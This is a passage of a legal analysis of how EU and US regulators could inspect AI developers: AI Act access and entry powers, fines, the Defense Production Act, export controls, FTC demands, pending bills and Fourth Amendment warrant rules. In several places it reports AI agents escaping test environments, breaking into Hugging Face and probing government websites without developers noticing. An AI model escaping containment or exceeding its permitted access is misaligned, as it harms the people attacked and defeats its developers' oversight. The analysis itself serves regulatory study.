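The implementing regulation's reference to "access to the infrastructure used for hosting" a model might fill this gap, since on a broad reading it allows officials to visit a data centre. Hosting infrastructure consists of servers in a building, and the regulation allows any level of access that employees have, which for some employees includes physical access to the servers. Providers of models with systemic risk must also protect their physical infrastructure, and officials cannot inspect physical safeguards such as door locks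 through an API. A recital in the original Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), introduces the AI Office's investigative tools with the word "including", so its list of documents, evaluations and corrective measures need not be complete.

On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only technical access, such as an administrator's login to the servers. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of Article 92 but cannot extend it, and Article 92 provides for access through "technical means and tools". Entering a building is not a technical means in the ordinary sense. The regulation also lets the Commission specify latency and throughput, which are properties of a remote connection. It has no rules on entry, sealing or police assistance, and gives no role to a judge.

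The narrow reading, that Articles 91 and 92 do not allow entry to premises, is much stronger. Entering business premises interferes with a right protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so the law has to provide for it clearly. In July 2026, the Parliament and Council clearly provided for entry for AI systems but left Articles 91 and 92, which cover models, unchanged. A company could cite this difference as evidence that the legislators did not intend to allow entry for models.

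The Commission can still learn a lot without entering a data centre. It can demand floor plans, security audits and records of who entered a server hall, then compare them with what it sees through an administrator's account. It cannot independently verify that the documents match the real building or that the account shows every machine. A provider may invite officials in, but if it refused them entry and the Commission fined it for that, a court would probably overturn the fine. Amending Article 92 to include a power of entry, with the limits and safeguards of Article 75a, would give the Commission a clear legal basis to inspect data centres in the Union.

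The AI Office might enter a company's premises to inspect a chatbot when its real aim is to learn about the model. Article 75a allows inspections for tasks under the section it belongs to, on enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 91* page shows that the powers over model providers are in a different section. Competition cases suggest how the courts would treat evidence about the model found during a chatbot inspection. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use documents from an inspection for an unrelated purpose, but could open a new inquiry into something it found by chance. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), it annulled two inspections because the Commission had told its inspectors beforehand about a separate suspicion. If these rules carry over to AI, officials who find evidence of poorly protected weights during a genuine chatbot inspection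 could follow it up under Articles 91 and 92, but an inspection that used the chatbot as a pretext would risk annulment.

### Research and internal use

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The AI Office cannot use Article 75a or Article 92 if the Act does not apply. A developer could therefore train and test a powerful model for months before the Act's duties clearly applied.

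The Hugging Face break-in, which took place during OpenAI's internal testing, has made this exclusion controversial. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts generally think the Act does not cover such incidents. But a Commission official argues that it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well. The official's argument stretches the Act's wording, though it makes sense as policy because an escaped agent harms its victims whether or not its developer had released it.

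The Act arguably covers some models that the public cannot use. According to recital 97, the duties for models should not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model if that use is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties can apply to internal use when either condition fails. For example, if a developer keeps its best model private but uses it to filter every answer from its public chatbot, the private model is arguably essential to a service, and the AI Office could ask to evaluate it. The Commission took a similar position in its July 2025 guidelines for model providers.

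A recital can guide the interpretation of the Act but cannot create a duty by itself. For systems, the operative text is more helpful, because it defines "putting into service" to include a provider's own use in the Union. If a company's staff in Dublin use an unreleased assistant to screen job applicants, the company has put that system into service. This definition would be much harder to apply to researchers in San Francisco who use a model only to design the next one, because they are outside the Union and can also invoke the research exclusion.

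Once a model is on the market, the Commission can ask for records of its training and early tests, because the duty to assess systemic risks includes risks that arise from the model's development. The Commission may get these records too late to prevent an accident during development.

### What a national judge may review

Some member states require officials to get a court's permission before entering business premises. The AI Office must apply for that permission there, and it may also apply as a precaution. Article 75a limits what the judge may examine, using a test that the Court of Justice developed in two competition cases.

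In January 1987 Commission inspectors went to the German chemical company Hoechst to look for evidence of a plastics cartel. Hoechst refused to let them in without a search warrant, and the Commission imposed a penalty of 1,000 ECU (the EU's accounting currency at the time) for each day of refusal. In *Hoechst* (1989) the Court of Justice held that the right to respect for the home did not cover business premises, but that EU law still protected companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. If a company resisted, the Commission needed help from the national authorities and had to respect national procedure. The national court could check that the use of force was not arbitrary or excessive, but could not decide for itself whether the inspection was necessary.

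In *Roquette Frères* (2002), a French starch producer objected to an inspection that a court in Lille had authorised without seeing the Commission's evidence. By then the European Court of Human Rights had extended the protection of the home to some business premises. The Court of Justice kept the *Hoechst* test but added that the judge could ask the Commission to explain in detail why it suspected an infringement, how serious the infringement was and how the company was involved. The judge still could not demand the Commission's file.

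Article 75a follows these judgments closely. A judge "shall promptly verify" that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask for the same explanations. The judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand material from the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can decide whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

Judges in the 27 member states cannot each decide whether an inspection is necessary, because a company might then concentrate its European staff in the country with the most sceptical courts. As a result, the national judge has to trust the AI Office's summary of its own evidence, and the company can obtain a full review only after the inspection. If the Court of Justice annuls the inspection decision, the Commission cannot use the evidence, but its officials will already have seen it.

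A judge assessing proportionality has more to consider in an AI case than in a cartel case, where copying emails about prices does limited damage. Copying a model's weights creates a second copy of something that may have cost billions to develop. Article 75a allows officials to copy "data and other records" but does not mention weights, and the implementing regulation's rules on access to weights apply only to evaluations under Article 92. A judge could reasonably ask why officials needed to take a copy of the weights away.

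### Outside experts and secrecy

The AI Office can use outsiders for both kinds of work. For model evaluations, the Commission can recruit them through a public call and a standing list, hire them under its ordinary procurement rules, or directly appoint members of the Act's scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts.

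An expert with access to a developer's weights could do great harm by leaking them or by taking what they learned to a rival. The implementing regulation therefore requires the Commission to check whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, protect sensitive information and maintain security throughout the appointment. The EU treaty's duty of professional secrecy also applies to them, even after the work ends.

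The provider can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if the provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. This standard is hard to meet, but it prevents a company from rejecting every competent evaluator in turn. The Commission may also remove an expert whose independence has come into serious doubt or whose security is inadequate.

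The weakest protection concerns where experts work afterwards. Outside lawyers and technical advisers who see the Commission's confidential file on behalf of a provider must report the move if they join that provider or one of its competitors within three years after the investigation. The regulation has no equivalent rule for the Commission's own evaluators. An evaluator could examine Anthropic's code and join Google months later, still bound to secrecy but with no duty to report the move. A ban on such moves would probably drive away good candidates, because the field is small and many specialists move between companies. Extending the reporting duty to evaluators would strengthen the protection and add little burden.

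Article 75a also allows the AI Office to appoint external experts and auditors, and the Act's general confidentiality rules cover them. Information from their monitoring goes to the relevant national authorities. A company might worry more about this sharing than about the experts themselves, because several governments could obtain its secrets.

### What refusal costs

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 allows fines when a provider intentionally or negligently breaches the underlying duties, fails to answer a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access for an evaluation.

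For AI systems, Article 75c sets different penalty amounts for different kinds of conduct and adds daily penalties to force a company to submit to an inspection.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under Article 75(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties the AI Office can check | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary, systemic risks | Banned practices and transparency; high-risk rules from December 2027 |
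| Deepest access | Weights, source code, hosting infrastructure, employee-level access | Entry, examination, copying, questioning, sealing |
| Limit on place | None for technical access; no clear right to enter a building | Operator's business premises in the Union |
| Fine for refusing access | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Fine for misleading answers | €15 million or 3% | €7.5 million or 1% |
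| Fine for a banned practice | Does not apply | €35 million or 7% |
| Daily penalty | None in Article 101 | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Physical enforcement | None | National authorities and, if needed, police |

The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for small and medium-sized providers of AI systems. The implementing regulation mentions periodic penalties for model providers when it sets time limits, but an implementing regulation cannot create a penalty that Article 101 does not include.

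A daily penalty is useful because a single fine gives a company no reason to admit inspectors once it has paid. A provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion has an average daily turnover of about €55 million, so it could owe up to €2.7 million for each day that it kept inspectors out. After 219 days, the payments would equal the maximum fine of €600 million. Most companies would admit inspectors long before then, though a company hiding something worth more than €600 million might not.

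### Dublin, Texas and a chatbot

Suppose this provider has an office in Dublin, trains and runs its model in its own data centre in Texas, and offers Europeans a chatbot built on that model. The AI Office receives two complaints from employees. According to one, the company designed the chatbot to manipulate lonely users into spending money. According to the other, dozens of contractors in Texas can copy the model's weights.

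The AI Office can use Article 75a because the manipulation complaint concerns a possible banned practice in an AI system, and the provider made both the system and the model. It informs the Irish authority, asks an Irish court for permission if Irish law requires it, and arrives in Dublin without warning the company. Officials seal the product team's office overnight, copy the design documents and ask staff to say who approved the chatbot's sales techniques. If the company refuses entry, the AI Office can ask the Irish authorities and the police for help, and can order daily penalties.

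Some of the evidence may be on servers in Texas. Article 75a allows officials to enter premises only in the Union, but it lets them examine relevant data on any medium. They could ask a Dublin employee to log in and open the files. The company might object that this amounts to a search in the United States. In *Nuctech* (2024), which concerned an inspection under the EU's foreign subsidies law, the General Court's president provisionally rejected a similar objection to handing over employees' mailboxes stored on servers in China. The AI Office would have a reasonable case for seeing files that the Dublin team normally uses, but a weaker one for files that only engineers in Texas can open.

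A Commission inspection in Dublin would not be unusual. Sorainen (2026) describes an unannounced inspection in Ireland from 2 to 5 December 2025, also under the foreign subsidies law, as part of an investigation of the online marketplace Temu. The Commission has since taken the preliminary view that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information, including some about its IT systems.

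The complaint about the weights concerns the model provider's duty to protect its model, so the AI Office has to start with Article 91. It can demand the security policy, the results of past audits and a list of everyone with access to the weights. If the answers are insufficient, it can use Article 92 to require an administrator's account on the Texas servers. Evaluators in Brussels could then test whether an ordinary contractor's login is enough to copy the weights.

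EU officials could not demand entry to the server hall in Texas. Article 92 probably gives no right to enter buildings, and officials would in any case need the consent of the United States to use such a power there. They also could not use the inspection in Dublin as a pretext to search for documents about security in Texas. If the company refused technical access, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million and, in a serious case, restrict the model in the EU. The company could then choose between giving access to its systems and leaving the European market.

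### Enforcement since August 2026

Accounts differ about when the Commission first used its new powers. Mondaq gives 29 August 2026, but Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Commission's statements rule out the later date, 29 August. In an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the requests and said the powers were first used that week. Borak (2026) reported the same day that a Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies had received requests. The 24th was the Monday of that week, and the 29th was the Saturday. The Commission does not appear to have published the exact day, so 24 August rests on Mätzler's account,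 which is consistent with the Commission's statements.

It is less clear whether the requests were binding. Mondaq calls them legally binding, while Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined if it answers and misleads the AI Office. But Article 75a concerns AI systems, and these requests asked model providers about their duties as model providers. Article 91 does not provide for voluntary requests. It obliges the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

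The requests were therefore very probably binding, whatever they were called. The letters might settle this, but the Commission has not published them. In practice, the Commission seems to treat a first request as a mild step. Euractiv reports that companies must answer, but that if one did not, the Commission would send another request before imposing any fine.

The Commission asked some leading developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a step before a possible formal investigation.

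On 11 September the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, went further, saying publicly that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments in which to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It will need these environments if it ever asks for model weights, because it would have trouble persuading a court that it should hold a copy if it could not store the weights safely.

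On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were responsible and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. This lack of knowledge is a serious problem for a regulator that relies on requests for information, because a company can answer honestly and still omit what it has not noticed.

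The AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August requests at that time. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a model evaluation under Article 92, an inspection under Article 75a or a fine on either basis. On 2 December the ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images took effect, which gives the AI Office another reason to enter a developer's premises. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that the Commission sent more requests for information that day to Google, Apple and Meta, under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

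## United States federal statutes that could authorise inspection

No federal statute lets officials enter an AI developer's premises to judge whether its models are safe, but some allow entry for other reasons. A workplace inspector may enter a data centre to check its wiring, and a law from the Korean War lets the president inspect anyone's premises for purposes connected with national defence. The Commerce Department can examine goods under export control, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents. Whether any of these powers extends to model safety depends mostly on why Congress granted it.

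### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to direct industry towards the war effort. Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) allows the president to "make such inspection of the books, records, and other writings, premises or property of" any person, demand reports and take sworn testimony. The president has delegated these powers to the Commerce Department. Because the section covers "any person", officials could inspect a cloud company's data centre as well as the developer's own offices.

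The power has several limits:

- The inspection must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the act.
- A competent authority must define its scope and purpose beforehand.
- The government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.
- The president must issue regulations that guarantee the second and third limits.

Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, which general sentencing law raises to $200,000 for an organisation. If a company defies a subpoena under section 705, a court can order it to testify or produce documents. Section 705 does not mention a similar order for entry, but section 706 lets the government ask a court to enforce any provision of the act. A company that still refused entry after a court order would be in contempt, so the inspection power in section 705 is enforceable.

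The Commerce Department already has rules for entry under one part of the Defense Production Act, the system that gives the government's orders priority over a company's other orders. Under section 700.71 of its regulations, an "inspection authorization" requires a company to let officials interview staff and examine records and property. If the company refuses, the department can ask a court for an inspection warrant.

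An AI developer would come under these rules if the government placed a priority order with it, which could happen. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, describes how the act came up in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic received a priority order, inspectors could check whether it was filling the order properly, but they would learn little about whether the model was safe.

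So far the government has used section 705 on AI developers only to collect information, not to inspect their facilities. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and capacity. The order did not name a section of the act, but in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) infer from the order's wording and from official statements that it relied mainly on section 705.

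According to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), the reports were due to begin in January 2024. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The revocation did not change the statute, so a new order could bring back the reports or add visits.

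Bullock and colleagues note that the Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. A 2003 amendment expressly allows studies of how well American industry can support national defence. A visit to count the chips in a data centre fits that purpose well. Officials checking whether contractors could steal a model's weights could argue that a theft would weaken the country's defences, but the connection with production is looser. Testing whether AI agents obey instructions has almost nothing to do with production, unless the military is buying the agents.

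The act also sets no safety standard for AI. An inspector who found badly protected weights could report them, but the company would not have broken any duty under the act.

### In force until 11 December

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past forty years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and the other in October and November 2025. Congress then extended the act to 30 January 2026 and, in its annual defence bill, to 30 September.

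The latest extension, in section 2004 of a short-term spending law, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The president signed the law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 705 was therefore still in force in early December, but it was due to expire within days and no further extension had been made public.

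The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a few sections that do not expire, and section 705 is not among them. However, section 705 grants the power while the act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". The government could argue that those words would be pointless if the section expired with the rest of the act. A company could reply that Congress listed the sections that survive and omitted this one.

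A sensible compromise would let officials use the extra two years to investigate violations committed while the act was in force. Starting a new series of AI inspections would be much harder to justify, because an inspection has to help enforce or administer the act, and little of the act would remain.

### Export controls: inspecting items

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises Commerce Department agents to demand records, issue subpoenas, make arrests and carry out search warrants. They can also inspect, search and seize export-controlled items in any form.

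Advanced AI chips are controlled items even when they are inside the United States. Some models may be too, since export control orders preceded the European Union's long wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The department could argue that a power to inspect chips must include a power to enter the building they are in, much as the AI Office might argue that access to "hosting infrastructure" includes the server hall. The argument has the same weakness, because the statute names items and vehicles but not premises. If the operator objected, agents would probably need a warrant.

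Export inspections also have a narrow purpose, which is to look for unlawful transfers. These include showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so an employee's complaint that foreign contractors can copy a model's weights could justify an investigation if the weights are controlled. A complaint that the model helps people make biological weapons would not justify one unless someone had also exported the model illegally.

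Export controls may be more useful to the government as a threat. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior defence official, promised to use them, among other tools, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. A company might let officials in to avoid export restrictions, but the visit would still require its consent.

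### The Federal Trade Commission: demanding documents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that assured customers its agents were under control, knowing they were not, could violate this ban even if no law specifically covered AI.

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September 2026 in Walker (2026), *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported the demands on 15 October, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News for *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer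 harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and plans to question top executives. Under the FTC Act, witnesses testify to the agency's investigators, although CBS News describes this testimony as "before Congress".

None of these accounts mentions a visit to either company, and the FTC Act does not provide for one. A civil investigative demand can require a company to provide documents, written answers, testimony and physical objects such as a hard drive, but it does not allow the FTC to search the company's premises for them. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

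Two older powers in the FTC Act are narrower still:

- Section 6 lets the agency require written reports without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies about chatbots that act as companions.
- Section 9 gives the agency access, at reasonable times, to the documents of a company under investigation. This sounds like a right to visit, but it covers documentary evidence only. Since 1980 Congress has also required consumer protection investigations to use civil investigative demands instead.

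The FTC might obtain a right of entry through a settlement. Its orders in merger cases often require a company to admit the agency's staff to its facilities during business hours, and breaking such an order can lead to civil penalties. A similar term in a settlement with an AI developer would add inspections to the existing duty not to deceive customers. The term would bind only that company, which would first have to agree to it or lose in litigation.

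### How far the old statutes stretch

The argument for using old statutes is strongest for section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Its wording is broad, and the act's definition of national defence now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face and probed government websites, the government could plausibly connect the security of AI companies with both.

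Courts also give agencies some freedom in how they inspect. In *Dow Chemical* (1986), after the company refused to admit federal environmental inspectors to its Michigan plant, the agency had the plant photographed from an aircraft. The Supreme Court held that an agency with a power to inspect does not need separate permission for every technique. By the same reasoning, officials who may inspect a developer's "property" under a 1950 statute could examine its servers with modern tools, even though the statute was written long before today's language models.

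Opponents of the 2023 order said that the act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues consider both objections legally dubious. The first is a poor fit for section 705, which only lets the government collect information. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Grabow (2026) argues more broadly in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Congress caused much of this expansion by repeatedly widening the definition of national defence, but a judge worried about the trend might still read the act narrowly.

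Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the government needs clear authority from Congress for a decision of vast economic or political significance. In February 2026 the court held that an emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, so a law is not exempt from it just because it concerns national security.

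A few visits to count chips would probably not raise a major question, because section 705 expressly covers premises and industry studies. Giving permanent inspectors the power to stop a training run would be more likely to raise one, because it would amount to a licensing system for a large industry, which Congress has never approved.

*Chevron* (1984) required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. This weakens the government's position most in export law, where the Commerce Department would need a court to read "items" as including buildings. It matters less for section 705, which mentions premises and lets the president decide what is necessary "in his discretion". *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to leave such choices to the executive,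 within limits that the courts enforce.

Workplace safety law shows how a court might apply a purpose limit. Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can enter almost any workplace, including a data centre. But when the agency told large employers in 2021 to require vaccination or regular testing for Covid-19, the Supreme Court blocked the rule, holding that the agency could regulate workplace dangers but not public health in general. Its inspectors could examine a data centre's electrical systems, but the company would have a good case for refusing to tell them whether a model could help terrorists.

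The Trump administration has so far relied on requests and declarations. In June 2026 it created a 30-day review of powerful models before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a launch. In October a White House task force declared that companies had a duty to report AI security incidents. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the story from other outlets, notes that the report specified neither a way to monitor compliance nor a penalty. If officials demanded incident records and tied the demand to the act's purposes, Section 705 could provide both the monitoring and the penalty.

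Bullock and colleagues conclude that existing powers cannot support a complete system for tracking and licensing advanced AI. Those powers cannot support a complete inspection system either. The Defense Production Act gives officials a right of entry, but it contains no safety duty for them to enforce. The FTC does have a duty to enforce, but must do so without a right of entry.

### Bills in Congress

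Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under their bill, the Energy Department would test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as source code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

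The bill demands unusually deep information from developers but does not give officials a right to enter a building. The Energy Department could test a copy of a model in its own laboratory, where the developer could not interfere, but it could not check whether the copy matched the version in use or who could walk into the developer's server hall.

The minimum fine of $1 million is small for a large company. It is less than 2% of daily revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The ban on deployment is a much stronger incentive, at least for models the company wants to sell. A model used only internally might not trigger the ban, although the duty to hand over materials could still apply.

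The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee and had not become law by early December 2026. It will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The bill has a sponsor from each party and could be reintroduced, but it would have to go through the whole process again.

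A 2026 bill that is not about AI could affect inspection powers sooner than AI-specific legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that H.R. 7688 would extend the Defense Production Act's expiring provisions to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but it had no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August. The bill would also limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Section 705 would remain in force, but these limits would make it harder for the government to inspect an AI developer by first placing a priority order with it.

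Congress might instead extend the act for a few months in another spending law. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists a stopgap into January or March 2027 among the likely outcomes for the programmes that expire on 11 December. A company that did not want an inspection could then try to delay it until the extension expired.

### What a complete inspection clause contains

Federal law has good models for an AI inspection clause. Section 8 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 allows inspection of workplaces, and section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows inspection of places that make or store products such as medicines. The table compares them with section 705 of the Defense Production Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

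| | Workplace safety act | Food and drug act | Defense Production Act, section 705 | Risk Evaluation bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Labor Department officers with credentials | Health department officers with credentials and a written notice | Officials acting for the president | Nobody; the Energy Department receives material |
| Place | Any workplace | Factories, warehouses and other establishments with covered products | Any person's premises | None |
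| When | Without delay, at reasonable times | At reasonable times | After officials define the scope and purpose | On request |
| What they examine | Conditions, machines and materials; private interviews | Equipment, materials and labels; for medicines, also records and processes | Records, premises, property; sworn testimony | Code, training data, weights, technical details |
| If the company refuses | The department goes to court | Crime; medicines and medical devices from the site become illegal to sell | Crime; court order | At least $1 million a day; no deployment |

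The food and drug act, as passed in 1938, made it a crime to refuse inspectors but also told them to get the owner's permission before entering. The government prosecuted the head of an apple-processing company in Washington state for refusing. In *United States v. Cardiff* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the conviction could not stand because the statute did not give owners fair warning of what it punished. Congress removed the need for permission the following year. An AI bill that required "cooperation" with the developer before each visit could have the same problem.

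Under the modern food and drug act, whether a place can be inspected depends on what is in it, not on who owns it. An AI clause could likewise cover any place where someone trains, stores or runs a covered model. Cloud companies would then have to admit inspectors too, which would avoid the kind of dispute over rented data centres that the EU's Article 75a could cause.

Since 2012, federal law has treated a medicine as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if its manufacturer delays or refuses a factory inspection, so refusal costs the company sales even without a fine. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on selling access to a model until inspectors had inspected the facility that runs it. As with the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, this would put less pressure on a company that kept its best model for its own research.

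The Occupational Safety and Health Act is better at getting information from staff. Inspectors can question employees in private, and an employee who believes a violation threatens physical harm can ask for an inspection. Anyone who gives unauthorised advance notice of an inspection faces up to six months in prison. All three rules would suit AI companies, whose staff may know about a problem long before it appears in a report. A clause for AI would also need to require companies to preserve logs, as an AI treaty would.

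The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars inspectors from most research data, except data on new medicines and certain other products. An AI inspection law could not copy this exclusion without leaving inspectors little to examine, because nearly all the evidence about a model's dangers comes from research. The law could still keep customer lists and prices off limits, as the act mostly does for food factories.

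The clause would also need a standard for inspectors to apply. Drug inspectors check factories against detailed manufacturing rules, and workplace inspectors enforce both specific standards and a general duty to protect employees from serious recognised hazards. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires developers to submit to testing but does not define an acceptable result. Congress could give inspectors something to check from their first visit by adding a short general duty, for example to protect model weights against theft and keep agents inside their test environments, and letting a regulator work out the details.

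## Constitutional limits on inspections in the United States

Any power that Congress gives inspectors to enter AI companies' premises must comply with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The amendment protects offices and warehouses as well as homes, and neither a statute nor a treaty can override it. It rarely prevents a regulatory inspection altogether, but if a company refuses entry, the inspectors usually need a warrant from a judge, who will require much less justification than in a criminal case.

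### Why inspectors need warrants

In 1959 the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, the conviction of a homeowner who had refused to admit a health inspector without a warrant. The Court largely overruled that decision in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). Roland Camara rented the ground floor of an apartment building in San Francisco. During a routine annual inspection, the building's manager told a housing inspector that Camara was living there, which the building's permit allegedly did not allow. Camara turned inspectors away three times because they had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him.

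The Supreme Court held that the tenant was entitled to insist on a warrant. When an inspector asks to enter, a tenant cannot tell whether the law requires the inspection, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has any authority at all. A judge can check all three without reconsidering the city's decision to inspect the area.

The Court also made this kind of warrant easy to get. In a criminal investigation, the police need probable cause to believe that they will find evidence in a particular place. A city that inspects every building for faulty wiring has no such reason to suspect any particular one. The Court therefore held that inspectors have probable cause if a building meets reasonable standards for choosing what to inspect, such as the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the area. Lawyers call a warrant issued on this basis an administrative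 warrant.

In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), decided the same day, the Supreme Court extended the rule to the parts of business premises that are not open to the public. Seattle had convicted a man for refusing to let the fire department into his locked warehouse during a citywide check. The Court compared entry with a subpoena for company records, which a company can challenge in court before it faces any penalty. It did not question licensing schemes that require an inspection before a business opens or sells a product. Congress might therefore be able to require an inspection before a developer releases a model, though the Court said it would judge such schemes case by case.

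Justice Clark, dissenting in both cases, feared that occupants would refuse far more often once they had a choice. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants had turned away inspectors on 2,540 of 16,171 visits, or about one in six. AI companies have better lawyers than most householders and more secrets to protect from competitors, so they might refuse even more often. But an AI inspectorate would visit dozens of sites rather than thousands, so it could apply for a warrant each time.

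In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the government asked the Supreme Court to exempt workplace safety inspections from the warrant requirement. In September 1975, a federal inspector had asked to see the working areas of a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused entry because the inspector had no warrant. The Labor Department argued that employers would hide hazards while its inspectors went to court. The Court rejected this argument because a judge could issue a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without hearing from the company, and the inspectors could then return unannounced.

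A warrant for such an inspection can be based on specific evidence of a violation or on a general plan for selecting companies by neutral criteria. The department's application to inspect Barlow's business neither described its plan nor explained why his company fell within it. An AI regulator would benefit from publishing its selection criteria before any company refuses an inspection, so that it can cite them when applying for a warrant.

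The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to records in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep details of their guests for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused risked six months in jail. The Court struck down the duty to hand over the records by five votes to four, because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. A simple administrative subpoena would meet this requirement, as long as the owner could challenge it. An officer who suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing.

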